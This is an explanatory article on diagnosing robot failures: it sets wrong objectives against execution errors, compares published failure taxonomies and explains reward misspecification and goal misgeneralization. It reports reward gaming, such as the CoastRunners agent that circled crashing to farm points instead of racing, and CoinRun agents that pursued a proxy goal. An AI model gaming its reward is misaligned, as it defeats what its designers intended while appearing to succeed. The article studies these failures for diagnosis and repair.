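# Telling wrong objectives from execution errors in robot failures

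## The steps between a request and a robot's movement

A robot fails when the outcome differs from what a person wanted. It may have competently pursued the wrong objective, or it may have pursued the right one but perceived, planned or moved badly, which is an execution error. Engineers need to know which happened, because a faulty objective and a faulty gripper require different repairs. But both kinds of failure can produce exactly the same movement, which makes them hard to tell apart by watching the robot.

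A robot arm is working at a kitchen counter that holds two dish racks. A person on the other side of the counter asks it to put a mug in the left-hand rack. The arm picks up the mug, carries it across and leaves it on the counter, just to the right of that rack. There are at least five possible explanations for this failure.

| What happened | What would repair it |
|---|---|
| The robot misjudged where the rack stood and let go of the mug a few centimetres off. | Recalibrate the camera, or replace the software that estimates distance. |
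| The robot took "left" for another place: the bare counter on the rack's left as seen from the robot's side, which is the person's right. | Reword the request, or train the robot on more ways of describing places. |
| The robot planned a path that the arm could not follow, and the arm stopped short. | Give the planner a better model of the arm and the rack. |
| The gripper lost its hold and the mug dropped beside the rack. | Change the grip or the fingers, or add a routine that tries again. |
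| The robot had learned to prefer the right side, because most mugs in its training ended up there. | Change the training data, or the formula that scores the robot's behaviour. |

The misjudged rack, the impossible path and the lost grip are execution errors. The lost grip is also a motor error, the narrowest kind of execution error, in which the movement itself goes wrong. The learned preference is a wrong objective. The misread "left" is harder to classify because the fault lies in language grounding, the linking of words to the objects, places and actions they refer to, but it leaves the robot heading for a place nobody asked for. Published classifications differ on such cases. *I-FailSense* (2025), for example, separates them from "control errors" and treats them as failures of high-level understanding.

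### A robot built from modules

The rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does is its policy. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, write it as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, q_t \mid L)$$

where, at time $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes the camera images $o_t$ and the positions of the robot's joints $q_t$ and, given the instruction $L$, returns an action $a_t$. The formula leaves open what happens inside $\pi$. It could be a chain of separate programs or one trained network.

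TiPToP, which Shen and colleagues built at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, is a chain. With the mug it would work roughly like this:

1. A camera on the wrist takes a pair of pictures from slightly different positions. One model works out from them how far away everything is, and another proposes ways to grip what it finds.
2. A vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, takes the picture and the instruction, draws a box around each object and writes the goal as a logical statement, here something like On(mug, left rack).
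3. Further software cuts each object out of the picture and builds a rough solid shape for it.
4. A planner lists possible sequences of actions (move, pick, move while holding, place) and searches for grips, positions and paths that avoid collisions and stay within the arm's reach. If a can blocks the mug, the planner can settle on a longer sequence that moves the can first.
5. A controller drives the joints along the chosen path, keeping the gripper within about 5 millimetres of it.

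The camera takes no pictures after the first pair, so if the mug slips on the way, the arm keeps moving with an empty gripper.

Each step produces output that a person can read, which helps with diagnosis. An engineer who finds the goal On(mug, counter) in the log knows that the system misread the instruction. If the goal is right but the reconstructed rack is ten centimetres from the real one, the fault is in perception. Shen and colleagues examined 173 trials this way and traced all 55 failures to a part of the system: 31 to grasping, 13 to badly reconstructed shapes, 6 to the vision-language model's detection of objects and 5 to the planner. These proportions are specific to TiPToP's design. Grasping causes most failures partly because the system looks only once and cannot retry a missed grip. TiPToP also uses no robot training data, so it is unsurprising that none of the failures came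 from a learned preference for one side.

*GeoMind* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks, also uses the intermediate predictions of other modular robots to find where failures arise. These predictions make a modular system more readable, but *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) notes that such a system may need several perception models, planning stages and robot-specific interfaces, all of which can add delay and engineering work.

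### A robot run by one network

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces most of that chain with a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. π0.5-DROID, the VLA that Shen and colleagues compared with their own system, runs 15 times a second. Each time, it takes the latest images and the positions of the joints and gripper, and returns a sequence of 15 actions, each containing joint speeds and a command to open or close the gripper. It does not have to produce a symbolic statement such as On(mug, left rack) at any point.

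Engineers usually train such a network by behaviour cloning, that is, by having it imitate recorded demonstrations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context VLA*, give the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log \pi(a_{t+k} \mid o_t, s_t, \ell, \text{earlier actions in the run})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the robot's own body, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_{t+k}$ the action the expert took. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$, which makes the expert's movements more probable, but $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't measure whether the network has linked the word "left" to the left side. If the words "left-hand rack" always came with the same sweep of the arm in training, the network can learn the sweep without learning what the words mean. Yang and colleagues argue that problems like this are common, since rewording an instruction or using an unfamiliar synonym routinely lowers success.

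Calling a VLA "one network" is a slight simplification. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes perception, "brain" and action modules inside a typical VLA. In Nvidia's GR00T, according to *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), the part that handles images and language is separate from the part that produces movement. But these parts exchange long lists of numbers, with no goal statement that an engineer could look up. An engineer cannot simply read the numbers either, according to Ahmed, Nag and colleagues in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), because a network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes pieces of many quantities.

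*TiPToP* compares a VLA with a modular system. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the VLA did slightly better, succeeding in 27 of 40 trials against the modular system's 22. On tasks that required working out which object the instruction meant, such as "the largest toy", the VLA succeeded in only 10 of 40 trials, against 26 for the modular system. The VLA may have understood these instructions less well, but success counts alone cannot distinguish a misread instruction from a clumsy reach for the correct toy.

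Many current systems fall between the two designs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable. In car factories it works with a second model. One model interprets the task and the workflow while the other controls the arms and hands, according to *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. Nvidia's GR00T 2 divides the work in a similar way. Where the reasoning model passes on its steps in words, an engineer can again read what one model passes to the other. If the words are right and the mug still lands beside the rack, the fault occurred later, but the words don't show whether the VLA misread the step or moved badly. General-purpose models have also begun to control robots directly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes one doing so without training for the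 task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9% success over 42 simulated tasks, according to Huxiu.

### Reward functions and what people teach

Some robots also learn from a reward function, a formula or trained model that scores behaviour and that training tries to maximize. In the simplest version, which Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out before building a more flexible one, the score of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

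$$r(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$$

The features $\phi(s)$ are measurements that might matter, such as the mug's distance from the left-hand rack, its tilt and its height above the counter. The weights $\theta$ set how much each feature counts. Designers can instead train a neural network to produce the score. They then don't have to list features in advance, but they have no labelled weights to inspect. With either method, the score of a whole movement is the sum of the scores of its states. In Mehta and Losey's system, a separate optimizer then searches for the movement with the highest total. All five mug stories can happen with a modular robot like this, because a bad score and a bad search are different faults.

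Few people can write down a good reward function by hand, so researchers try to infer one from what people do. A person can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, make a comparison by watching two movements and picking the better one, or give a correction by pushing the arm while it moves. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options. If each option $c$ stands for a movement with reward $r(c)$, the probability that the person picks it is

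$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one of two movements scores 2 points more than the other and $\beta$ is 1. The person should then pick it about 88% of the time. The robot runs this reasoning backwards: having seen the choice, it shifts its belief towards reward functions that made the choice likely. In a comparison the options are the two movements on show. In a demonstration they are all the movements the person could have performed, and in a correction all the pushes the person could have given.

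How much the robot learns depends on how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal, but only one crosses the rug. If the person prefers the route that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that favours the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. Similarly, a robot cannot learn which rack to use from a hundred comparisons between movements that all end in the left-hand rack.

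Corrections have the opposite problem, since a single push changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction perfectly and still infer the wrong reason for it. They tested a scene with a harmless cup beside the laptop. When trained only on the robot's movements, none of their models attributed the preference to the laptop; all of them learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the researchers moved the laptop and kept the robot's motion fixed, one model learned something close to the true preference. They generated this teaching data themselves, so it is not yet known how well ordinary users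 would do.

A robot can also learn from both imitation and reward. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that learns from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts, using a value function, a second model that estimates how much reward is still to come. A VLA trained purely by imitation has no reward function to examine, only the demonstrations and the instructions attached to them.

### Intended, specified and learned objectives

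"The robot's objective" can therefore mean several things. The intended objective is what the person wants the robot to achieve, such as getting the mug into the left-hand rack. The specified objective is the one expressed in the reward function, instruction or training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" to mean conveying the designers' wishes to a system, and notes that for many tasks the finer points of those wishes are hard to express mathematically. The learned objective is what the trained robot's behaviour is actually directed towards.

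The objective can go wrong either when the designer specifies it or when the robot learns it. If the designer's formula gives full marks to any mug within ten centimetres of the rack, including one on the counter, the objective is misspecified. If the demonstrations all end in the correct rack, but that rack was also the nearest to the sink every time, the robot may learn to head for the sink. The objective is then mislearned, which researchers also call goal misgeneralization. The two errors need different repairs, since rewriting a correct formula would not stop the robot from heading for the sink.

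### Detecting, diagnosing, and who decides that something failed

Much of the monitoring software for robots detects that something has gone wrong but does not diagnose why. Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), raises an alarm when a robot's actions become erratic or when a vision-language model classifies the robot as making no progress. Such an alarm could go off in any of the five stories about the mug.

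Ahmed and colleagues tried to use one method both to detect failures and to identify their type. They split a VLA's internal activity into simpler components and named many of them, for example "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early, and the named components are meant to distinguish the two. Detection worked very well in some simulated tests. On π0.5, a failed attempt received a higher alarm score than a successful one about 99 times in 100. Identifying the type of failure went much worse. The written diagnosis was right for 15 of 48 failures of another VLA, OpenVLA, and for about a third of those of π0.5, roughly what a mechanical rule achieved from the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the stages of the task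 that their named components cover, so naming more components might help. Identifying a wrong objective is harder than telling these types of failure apart, because the types were fairly concrete. On a physical robot, for instance, the main confusion was between a lid that the hand never grasped and a lid that it grasped but did not place.

People can also disagree about whether a robot failed at all. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robotic hospital supply cart, separates system-perspective errors, such as a broken sensor or delayed speech, from user-perspective errors, which a person can experience even when the hardware and software work as designed. In an example from *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024), a user asks a household robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household has already told it to keep the counter clear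 because of wet paint, so it puts them on the table. The user doesn't know about the paint and is confused.

A sixth possible explanation for the misplaced mug is that a housemate had asked the robot to keep the left-hand rack free. A designer who checked the logs would find every part working correctly, but the person at the counter would still have a mug in the wrong place. This mismatch can affect what the robot learns. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that people's decisions to interrupt a robot do not always match its actual success or failure at the task. If the person now pushes the arm towards the left-hand rack, a robot that learns from corrections may take the push as evidence that the housemate's request no longer applies.

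## How robot failures have been classified

Many classifications of robot failure borrow from research on human error, especially the work of the psychologist James Reason. In 1990 Reason described an error as a planned series of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. He divided errors into three types. A slip is a right plan carried out badly, a lapse is a right plan forgotten partway through, and a mistake is a wrong plan. Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

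Reason separates the types of error by asking what the person intended. If the person meant to act but the actions didn't go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but the outcome was still wrong, it is probably a mistake. An investigator can ask a physician which dose they meant to give, but a VLA may have no record of its goal.

The University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's 1990 definitions, under which a mistake can lie in "the selection of an objective" as well as in the choice of means. The scheme therefore covers robots that pursue a wrong objective. A slip and a mistake can also occur together, because the definition of a slip doesn't depend on whether the plan was good, and the definition of a mistake doesn't depend on whether the actions followed the plan. For example, a robot that sets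 off for the wrong rack and drops the mug on the way has made a mistake in choosing the rack and a slip in dropping the mug.

Errors caused by habit are harder to classify. Reason groups misidentifying objects and signals with slips and lapses. For example, train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that point. By the same logic, someone who means to use the left-hand rack but reaches for the right-hand one out of habit has slipped, while someone who believes mugs belong on the right has made a mistake. If a network has learned to favour the right-hand rack, it is unclear which description fits, because there is no separate intention to compare with the movement.

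### Classifying failures by their source

Older classifications mostly sorted robot failures by the source of the fault. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews several of them. Carlson and Murphy studied ground vehicles used in search and rescue and by the military. They separated physical failures, in parts such as sensors, power supplies and communications, from human failures. Human failures included design failures, such as programming a robot to greet people with "goodbye", and interaction failures, in which someone unintentionally breaks an operating procedure. Carlson and Murphy also used the words "slip" and "mistake", but for errors by the people operating the robot. Steinbauer collected failures from teams at the RoboCup robot competitions and sorted them into hardware, software, algorithms and interaction.

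Honig and Oron-Gilad combined these schemes into one with two main branches. Technical failures come from the robot's hardware or software. Interaction failures come from uncertainties in dealing with the environment, other agents and people, and they include human errors and breaches of social norms. They also distinguish a fault from the error and the failure that follow it. For example, poor lighting (the fault) can cause a face recognition error, which makes the robot fail at its task.

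Researchers still use the two branches, for example in *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), but the boundary between them is disputed. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, objects that a conversation is a joint achievement, so everyone taking part shares the blame for a breakdown. Vague requests raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a user asks a robot for "a drink" without naming one. They class this as human error, but one could as easily fault a robot that guesses instead of asking.

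The robot that says "goodbye" is the closest example to a misspecified objective in these older schemes. All its parts work, and it follows its program exactly. A mislearned objective fits these schemes less well because nobody wrote it into the robot, although one could call a badly chosen set of demonstrations a design failure.

### Classifying failures by stage

Newer schemes for robot arms mostly sort failures by the stage of the work at which they occur. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, use three levels with two types each:

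- Task planning: the robot skips a step, or picks the wrong object.
- Motion planning: the hand goes to the wrong position, or arrives at the wrong angle.
- Execution control: the gripper doesn't close properly, or the robot acts at the wrong time.

They define these types mathematically. Each stage $i$ of a task has a correct hand position $p_i$, hand orientation $q_i$, gripper closure $G_i$, object $b_i$ and time $t_i$. A tilde marks what the robot actually did. A position error is then

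$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i + \delta p_i$$

where $\delta p_i$ is the distance and direction by which the hand missed. A grasping error is $\tilde{G}_i < G_i$, and a wrong object is any $\tilde{b}_i$ other than $b_i$.

RoboFAC contains 9,440 failed attempts, but Ye and colleagues produced them on purpose, so the proportion of each type doesn't show how often it occurs in practice. They made 8,960 in simulation by inserting faulty code at chosen stages, and 480 by steering a real SO-100 arm by hand. In a separate experiment, a model gave advice to a VLA on four tasks with cubes. After five attempts, the VLA succeeded 47.5% of the time without advice, 50% with advice about which steps to take and 61.25% with advice about how to move. Ye and colleagues infer that most natural failures came from inaccurate execution rather than from misunderstanding the task. This evidence is indirect, because advice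 can help without addressing the original cause. Misunderstanding is also unlikely in a task as simple as pushing a cube to a target.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses only two levels. A planning error occurs when the task is divided into subtasks incorrectly, and an execution error occurs when the robot fails to complete a subtask. The planning types are a wrong object, a wrong placement or state, a wrong order, a missing subtask and subtasks that contradict each other. In simulation, the execution types are a gripper that doesn't close, an imprecise grasp or push, a wrong object and a wrong placement or state. Wrong objects and wrong placements therefore appear at both levels. For example, picking up the wrong mug is a planning error if the written plan names that mug, and an execution error if the plan names the right one.

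For recordings of real robots, Pacaud and colleagues created two other types of execution failure. In one, they replaced the final picture with the starting picture, so that the robot seemed to have made no progress. In the other, they kept a successful recording but changed its instruction. For example, a recording of a robot correctly moving a spoon would count as a failure if the new instruction asked for a fork.

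Pacaud and colleagues also labelled real failures of a modular system, 3D-LOTUS++, taking three from each of 92 simulated tasks. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their artificial data. They then trained a model to detect failures, and it did worst on some of the types closest to a wrong objective. It detected every plan with contradictory subtasks but only 63% of those with a wrong object. Among execution failures, it detected 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of wrong placements or states.

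### What the counts show

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted failures that arose naturally. They ran four policies on a cheap robot arm, the SO-101, with 20 trials of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Three were VLAs. The fourth, ACT, learned by imitation without pretraining on pictures and text.

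Yu and Qiu used four labels. Grasp instability means the robot fails to get or keep hold of an object. A repetition loop means it repeats actions without progress. State mismatch means it continues as though something false were true, for example by transporting an object it never picked up. Precision misalignment means it misses a tight fit despite doing everything else correctly.

| Policy | Failures in 80 trials | Grasp instability | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Precision misalignment |
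|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 94% | 92% | 98% | 15% |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 93% | 94% | 70% | 7% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 35 | 91% | 91% | 46% | 14% |

Yu and Qiu compare "semantic" with "execution" failures. They use state mismatch as the semantic share and the average of grasp instability and repetition loops as the execution share. They leave out precision misalignment because it depends on the task. They conclude that execution instability is the main source of failure for every policy.

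The numbers support this less firmly than they seem to. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failure a single main label, but every row totals more than 240%, so most failures must have received several. Grasp instability and repetition loops also occur at almost the same rate, and a robot that misses its grip and keeps trying would get both labels for one problem. For ACT, the semantic share (98%) is higher than the execution share (93%).

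In the colour-sorting task, the instruction was to put the pink block on the plate and remove the others. The four policies failed in 77 of 80 trials, and Yu and Qiu recorded grasp instability in 75 of those failures. None of the four labels records which block the robot was reaching for, so the counts don't show how many of the 75 involved the wrong block.

Yang and colleagues sort failures into perception, grounding and control errors. They compare two versions of a VLA, both helped by outside tools that locate the gripper and the objects. Their own version, VLA-Talker, receives this evidence as text. The alternative, Gen-CoT, learned to write out the evidence itself before acting. In a perception error, the evidence was wrong or missing. In a grounding error, the evidence was right but the network failed to connect it to what the instruction referred to. In a control error, the plan was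 right but the movement was imprecise.

| Type of error | Share of Gen-CoT's failures | Share of VLA-Talker's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Grounding | 57.9% | 21.4% |
| Control | 23.6% | 69.4% |

These are shares of failures, so the higher control figure doesn't mean that VLA-Talker moves less precisely. Yang and colleagues don't say how many failures they sorted. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, VLA-Talker failed 2.6% of the time. If the shares apply there, control errors caused about 1.8 failures per 100 attempts. For Gen-CoT, Yang and colleagues give a failure rate of 3.8% in one comparison and 12.4% in another, which would mean about 0.9 or 2.9 control errors per 100 attempts. Depending on which rate is right, VLA-Talker would have made either twice as many control errors as Gen-CoT or over a third fewer.

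In the example of a grounding error, Gen-CoT had to open a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It correctly wrote that the door was closed but wrongly wrote that the door opened to the right, and the arm then approached from the wrong side. The mistake was in the description of the door rather than the interpretation of the request, so this case also differs from misreading "left".

### Three mugs under six schemes

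Suppose a person asks a robot to put the white mug in the left-hand rack. In one trial, the robot picks up the mug and drops it on the way. In another, it neatly puts a blue mug in the left-hand rack. In a third, it neatly puts the white mug in the right-hand rack, where most of the mugs in its training ended up. The table applies each scheme's definitions to these trials.

| Scheme | Dropped mug | Wrong mug | Rack favoured in training |
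|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's types | Slip | Slip if the robot misidentified the mug, mistake if it chose the blue one | Mistake, or a slip if one treats the preference as a habit |
| Honig and Oron-Gilad | Technical | Technical, or interaction if the request was vague | Technical, probably a design failure |
| RoboFAC, from Ye and colleagues | Execution control: grasping error | Task planning: wrong object | Motion planning: position error |
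| Guardian, from Pacaud and colleagues | Execution: wrong placement | Planning or execution, depending on the written plan | Planning or execution, depending on the written plan |
| SO-101 benchmark, from Yu and Qiu | Grasp instability, plus state mismatch if the arm carries on | No exact label; state mismatch is closest | No exact label; state mismatch is closest |
| In-Context VLA, from Yang and colleagues | Control | Perception or grounding | Grounding |

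The schemes differ least on the dropped mug. Even there, if the arm carries on with an empty gripper, the SO-101 count adds a "semantic" failure, although the robot understood the request. The wrong mug can be classified as a failure of planning, execution, perception or grounding.

The wrong-rack failure is the hardest to classify. RoboFAC has no type for a wrong destination, so the closest match is a hand in the wrong position. That puts a robot that chose the wrong rack in the same category as one that aimed for the correct rack and missed by three centimetres. If the written plan names the left-hand rack, Guardian puts the trained preference in the same execution type as the dropped mug. Engineers who relied on either label could recalibrate a camera or replace a gripper when the fault was in the training data.

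The schemes disagree partly because they mix descriptions of failures with explanations of them. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between an error's phenotype (how it appears) and its genotype (what contributed to it). A repetition loop is a phenotype, since a robot can repeat itself for many reasons, while a grounding error is a genotype. An observer can often see a phenotype in a video but has to infer a genotype.

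### Whether a wrong objective has a category

These schemes arguably have no category for a wrong objective because they define success as following the instruction. A robot with a wrong objective would then count only as having failed to follow the instruction, and annotators would have to file the failure under planning or semantics.

The argument is largely right about the four recent schemes. Ye and colleagues define a wrong object by reference to the instruction. Pacaud and colleagues can even turn a success into a failure by editing the text. Yu and Qiu judge each trial against fixed criteria that match the task's instruction, and Yang and colleagues define grounding by what the instruction refers to. None of the four has a separate category for a robot that competently pursues a different goal. But as the wrong-rack example shows, annotators could file such a failure under motion planning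 or execution as well as under planning or semantics.

The argument fails for the older classification schemes. Reason judges errors against the person's own intention, and his category of "mistakes" includes choosing a wrong objective. Carlson and Murphy's category of design failures can include a robot that follows a bad program exactly.

The recent schemes also miss cases where a robot follows the instruction but the person doesn't get what they wanted. Suppose the person says only "put the mug in the rack", meaning the left-hand one, and the robot uses the right-hand rack because of a preference it learned in training. The trial counts as a success under the instruction, so nobody looks for a cause. Bremers and colleagues would count it as an error, because they define errors as "actions not as intended" and leave the judgement to the people involved.

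Yu and Qiu noticed a related problem while designing their benchmark. In early experiments, policies could sometimes complete tasks about colours or positions by relying on learned correlations, without the understanding that the tasks were meant to test. They therefore built the benchmark around execution. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the benchmark still counts a policy as successful if it reaches the correct block by relying on such a correlation.

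There is also a practical argument for leaving wrong objectives out. All four schemes label individual attempts, whereas a learned preference is a pattern across many attempts. If a robot puts one mug in the right-hand rack, the cause could be a preference, a misheard word or a mix-up between the racks. An annotator who sees only that attempt has little basis for choosing "wrong objective", even if the form offers that label.

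### Blaming the earliest responsible step

Failures often involve several faults, so a classification scheme needs a rule for counting them. Yang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage responsible for it. If the detector marks the blue mug as the white one, and the robot reaches for it and fumbles the grip, the failure counts as a perception error. This rule keeps the totals at 100% and avoids attributing an earlier stage's error to a later one. Yu and Qiu's method instead classifies each failure by its dominant cause, which requires judging which fault mattered most.

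The earliest-step rule undercounts later faults because it records only the first fault in each attempt. Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times. It picks the wrong object in 30 attempts, and its grip fails in one attempt out of five, whichever object it holds. On average, 6 of the 30 wrong-object attempts also include a bad grip, but the rule counts them only as grounding failures. The tally is 30 grounding failures and 14 control failures, so control accounts for 32% of the total. If engineers then fix the choice of object completely, the tally becomes 20 control failures, or 100% of the total, although the gripper hasn't changed. This effect could explain some of the difference between Gen-CoT and VLA-Talker.

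The earliest fault may also not fully explain the failure. Reason makes this point about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, where an operator's slip was necessary for the explosion but could not have caused it alone. In the blue mug example, correcting the detector would not have made the attempt succeed if the gripper would have fumbled the white mug too.

Pacaud and colleagues reduce this problem when they examine the mistakes of their own failure detector. They can check each stage separately because the detector writes a description of the pictures and then an analysis. Their annotator looked for the first stage that went wrong, but judged the analysis by whether it followed from the description, even if the description was false. Inaccurate descriptions accounted for 68% to 93% of the mistakes, depending on the dataset.

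The rule also depends on where the list of stages begins. Yang and colleagues' list starts with the evidence about the scene in front of the robot. The preference for the right-hand rack started earlier, when someone collected the demonstrations, so an annotator who follows the rule correctly will trace the failure to grounding rather than to the training data.

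## What makes an objective wrong

An objective is misspecified when the specified objective differs from the intended one, and mislearned when the learned objective differs from a correctly specified one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the same division in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but call the intended, specified and learned objectives "ideal", "design" and "revealed".

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) points out that a robot with a misspecified objective usually earns a high reward for doing something unwanted, while a robot with a mislearned objective usually earns a low reward because it is pursuing something else. An engineer who has the reward function can therefore use it to score a failed attempt. If a mug on the bare counter gets the full reward, the reward function is wrong. If it gets a low reward, the reward function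 is right about this case, and the fault is more likely to be in what the robot learned or in how it perceived, planned or moved.

### Rewards that leave out or misweight something

Suppose a designer gives the robot 10 points for putting a mug in the left-hand rack and scores nothing else. A robot that throws the mug in and chips it still gets all 10 points, because the formula doesn't include damage.

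A designer can also include the right features but weight them badly. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point for every second the robot takes. Placing the mug in the rack takes 14 seconds and scores 10 − 14 = −4. Putting it down on the nearest counter takes 3 seconds and scores −3, so a robot that maximizes its score leaves the mug on the counter. With a penalty of half a point per second, the rack scores 3 and the counter −1.5, so the robot puts the mug in the rack.

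OpenAI ran into this kind of problem when it rewarded an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in a circle instead of finishing the race, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this earned the most points (Hadshar, 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*). Someone who watched without knowing the reward could easily have concluded that the agent couldn't steer.

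### Misjudging what a person could have chosen

A robot can also infer a wrong reward function from a person's choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

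The error comes from the set of options in Jeon and colleagues' formula for choices. The robot assumes that the person rejected every option in the set that they didn't choose. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two theories, one in which the shopper values the flashy packet 2 points more than the cheap one, and one in which the shopper values the cheap packet 2 points more. If $\beta$, the shopper's reliability, is 1 and the set contains both packets, the purchase of the flashy packet raises the robot's confidence in the first theory from 50% to 88%. If the set contains only the packet that the shopper noticed, the purchase is certain under both theories, so the robot should stay at 50%.

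Similarly, a person in the kitchen who finds the arm heavy might guide it to the right-hand rack because they cannot push it as far as the left-hand one. If the robot assumes that both racks were within reach, it will learn a preference for the right. The reward function passed to the planner is then misspecified, even though the person's choice was sincere and the robot's arithmetic was correct. Rewriting the weights by hand would help only until the robot learned from the next push.

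Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids containing lava and a goal square to measure how much reward is lost when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried. The worst losses came when the person's real options only partly overlapped with the ones the robot assumed, and the person lacked the best option. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for the true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

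Small mismatches can also do harm. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. These people were all simulated, so the results show how bad the error can be but not how often real users would cause it. A robot can detect the mismatch by itself only when the person does something outside the set of options it assumed they were considering.

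### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of a mislearned objective. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

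The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. The reward function didn't cause this failure, since it gave reward only for the coin.

The objective "go to the wall" would also explain this behaviour. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, which favours "go right". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates at the wall, so one trained system can contain two different wrong objectives.

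Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version with an invisible coin. The agent trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin, so it was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them. The experiment remains a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization and appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

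### How training history shapes the learned objective

The 2% figure does not hold for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training kept producing mice that headed for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share, while a task in which the cheese usually sat on a dish needed only about 1%.

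They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the true goal and a proxy, such as reaching the corner, differ on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept one that pursues the proxy. Whether it does also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

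Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, because an agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved. In their experiments, this usually worked better than ordinary training. The method requires a reward function that is correct in unusual situations and a way to produce those situations, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

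Agents often learn in several stages, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents retain from the earlier ones. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second object. After training, they offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though most pairs were unlike anything in training. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the favoured object in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting.

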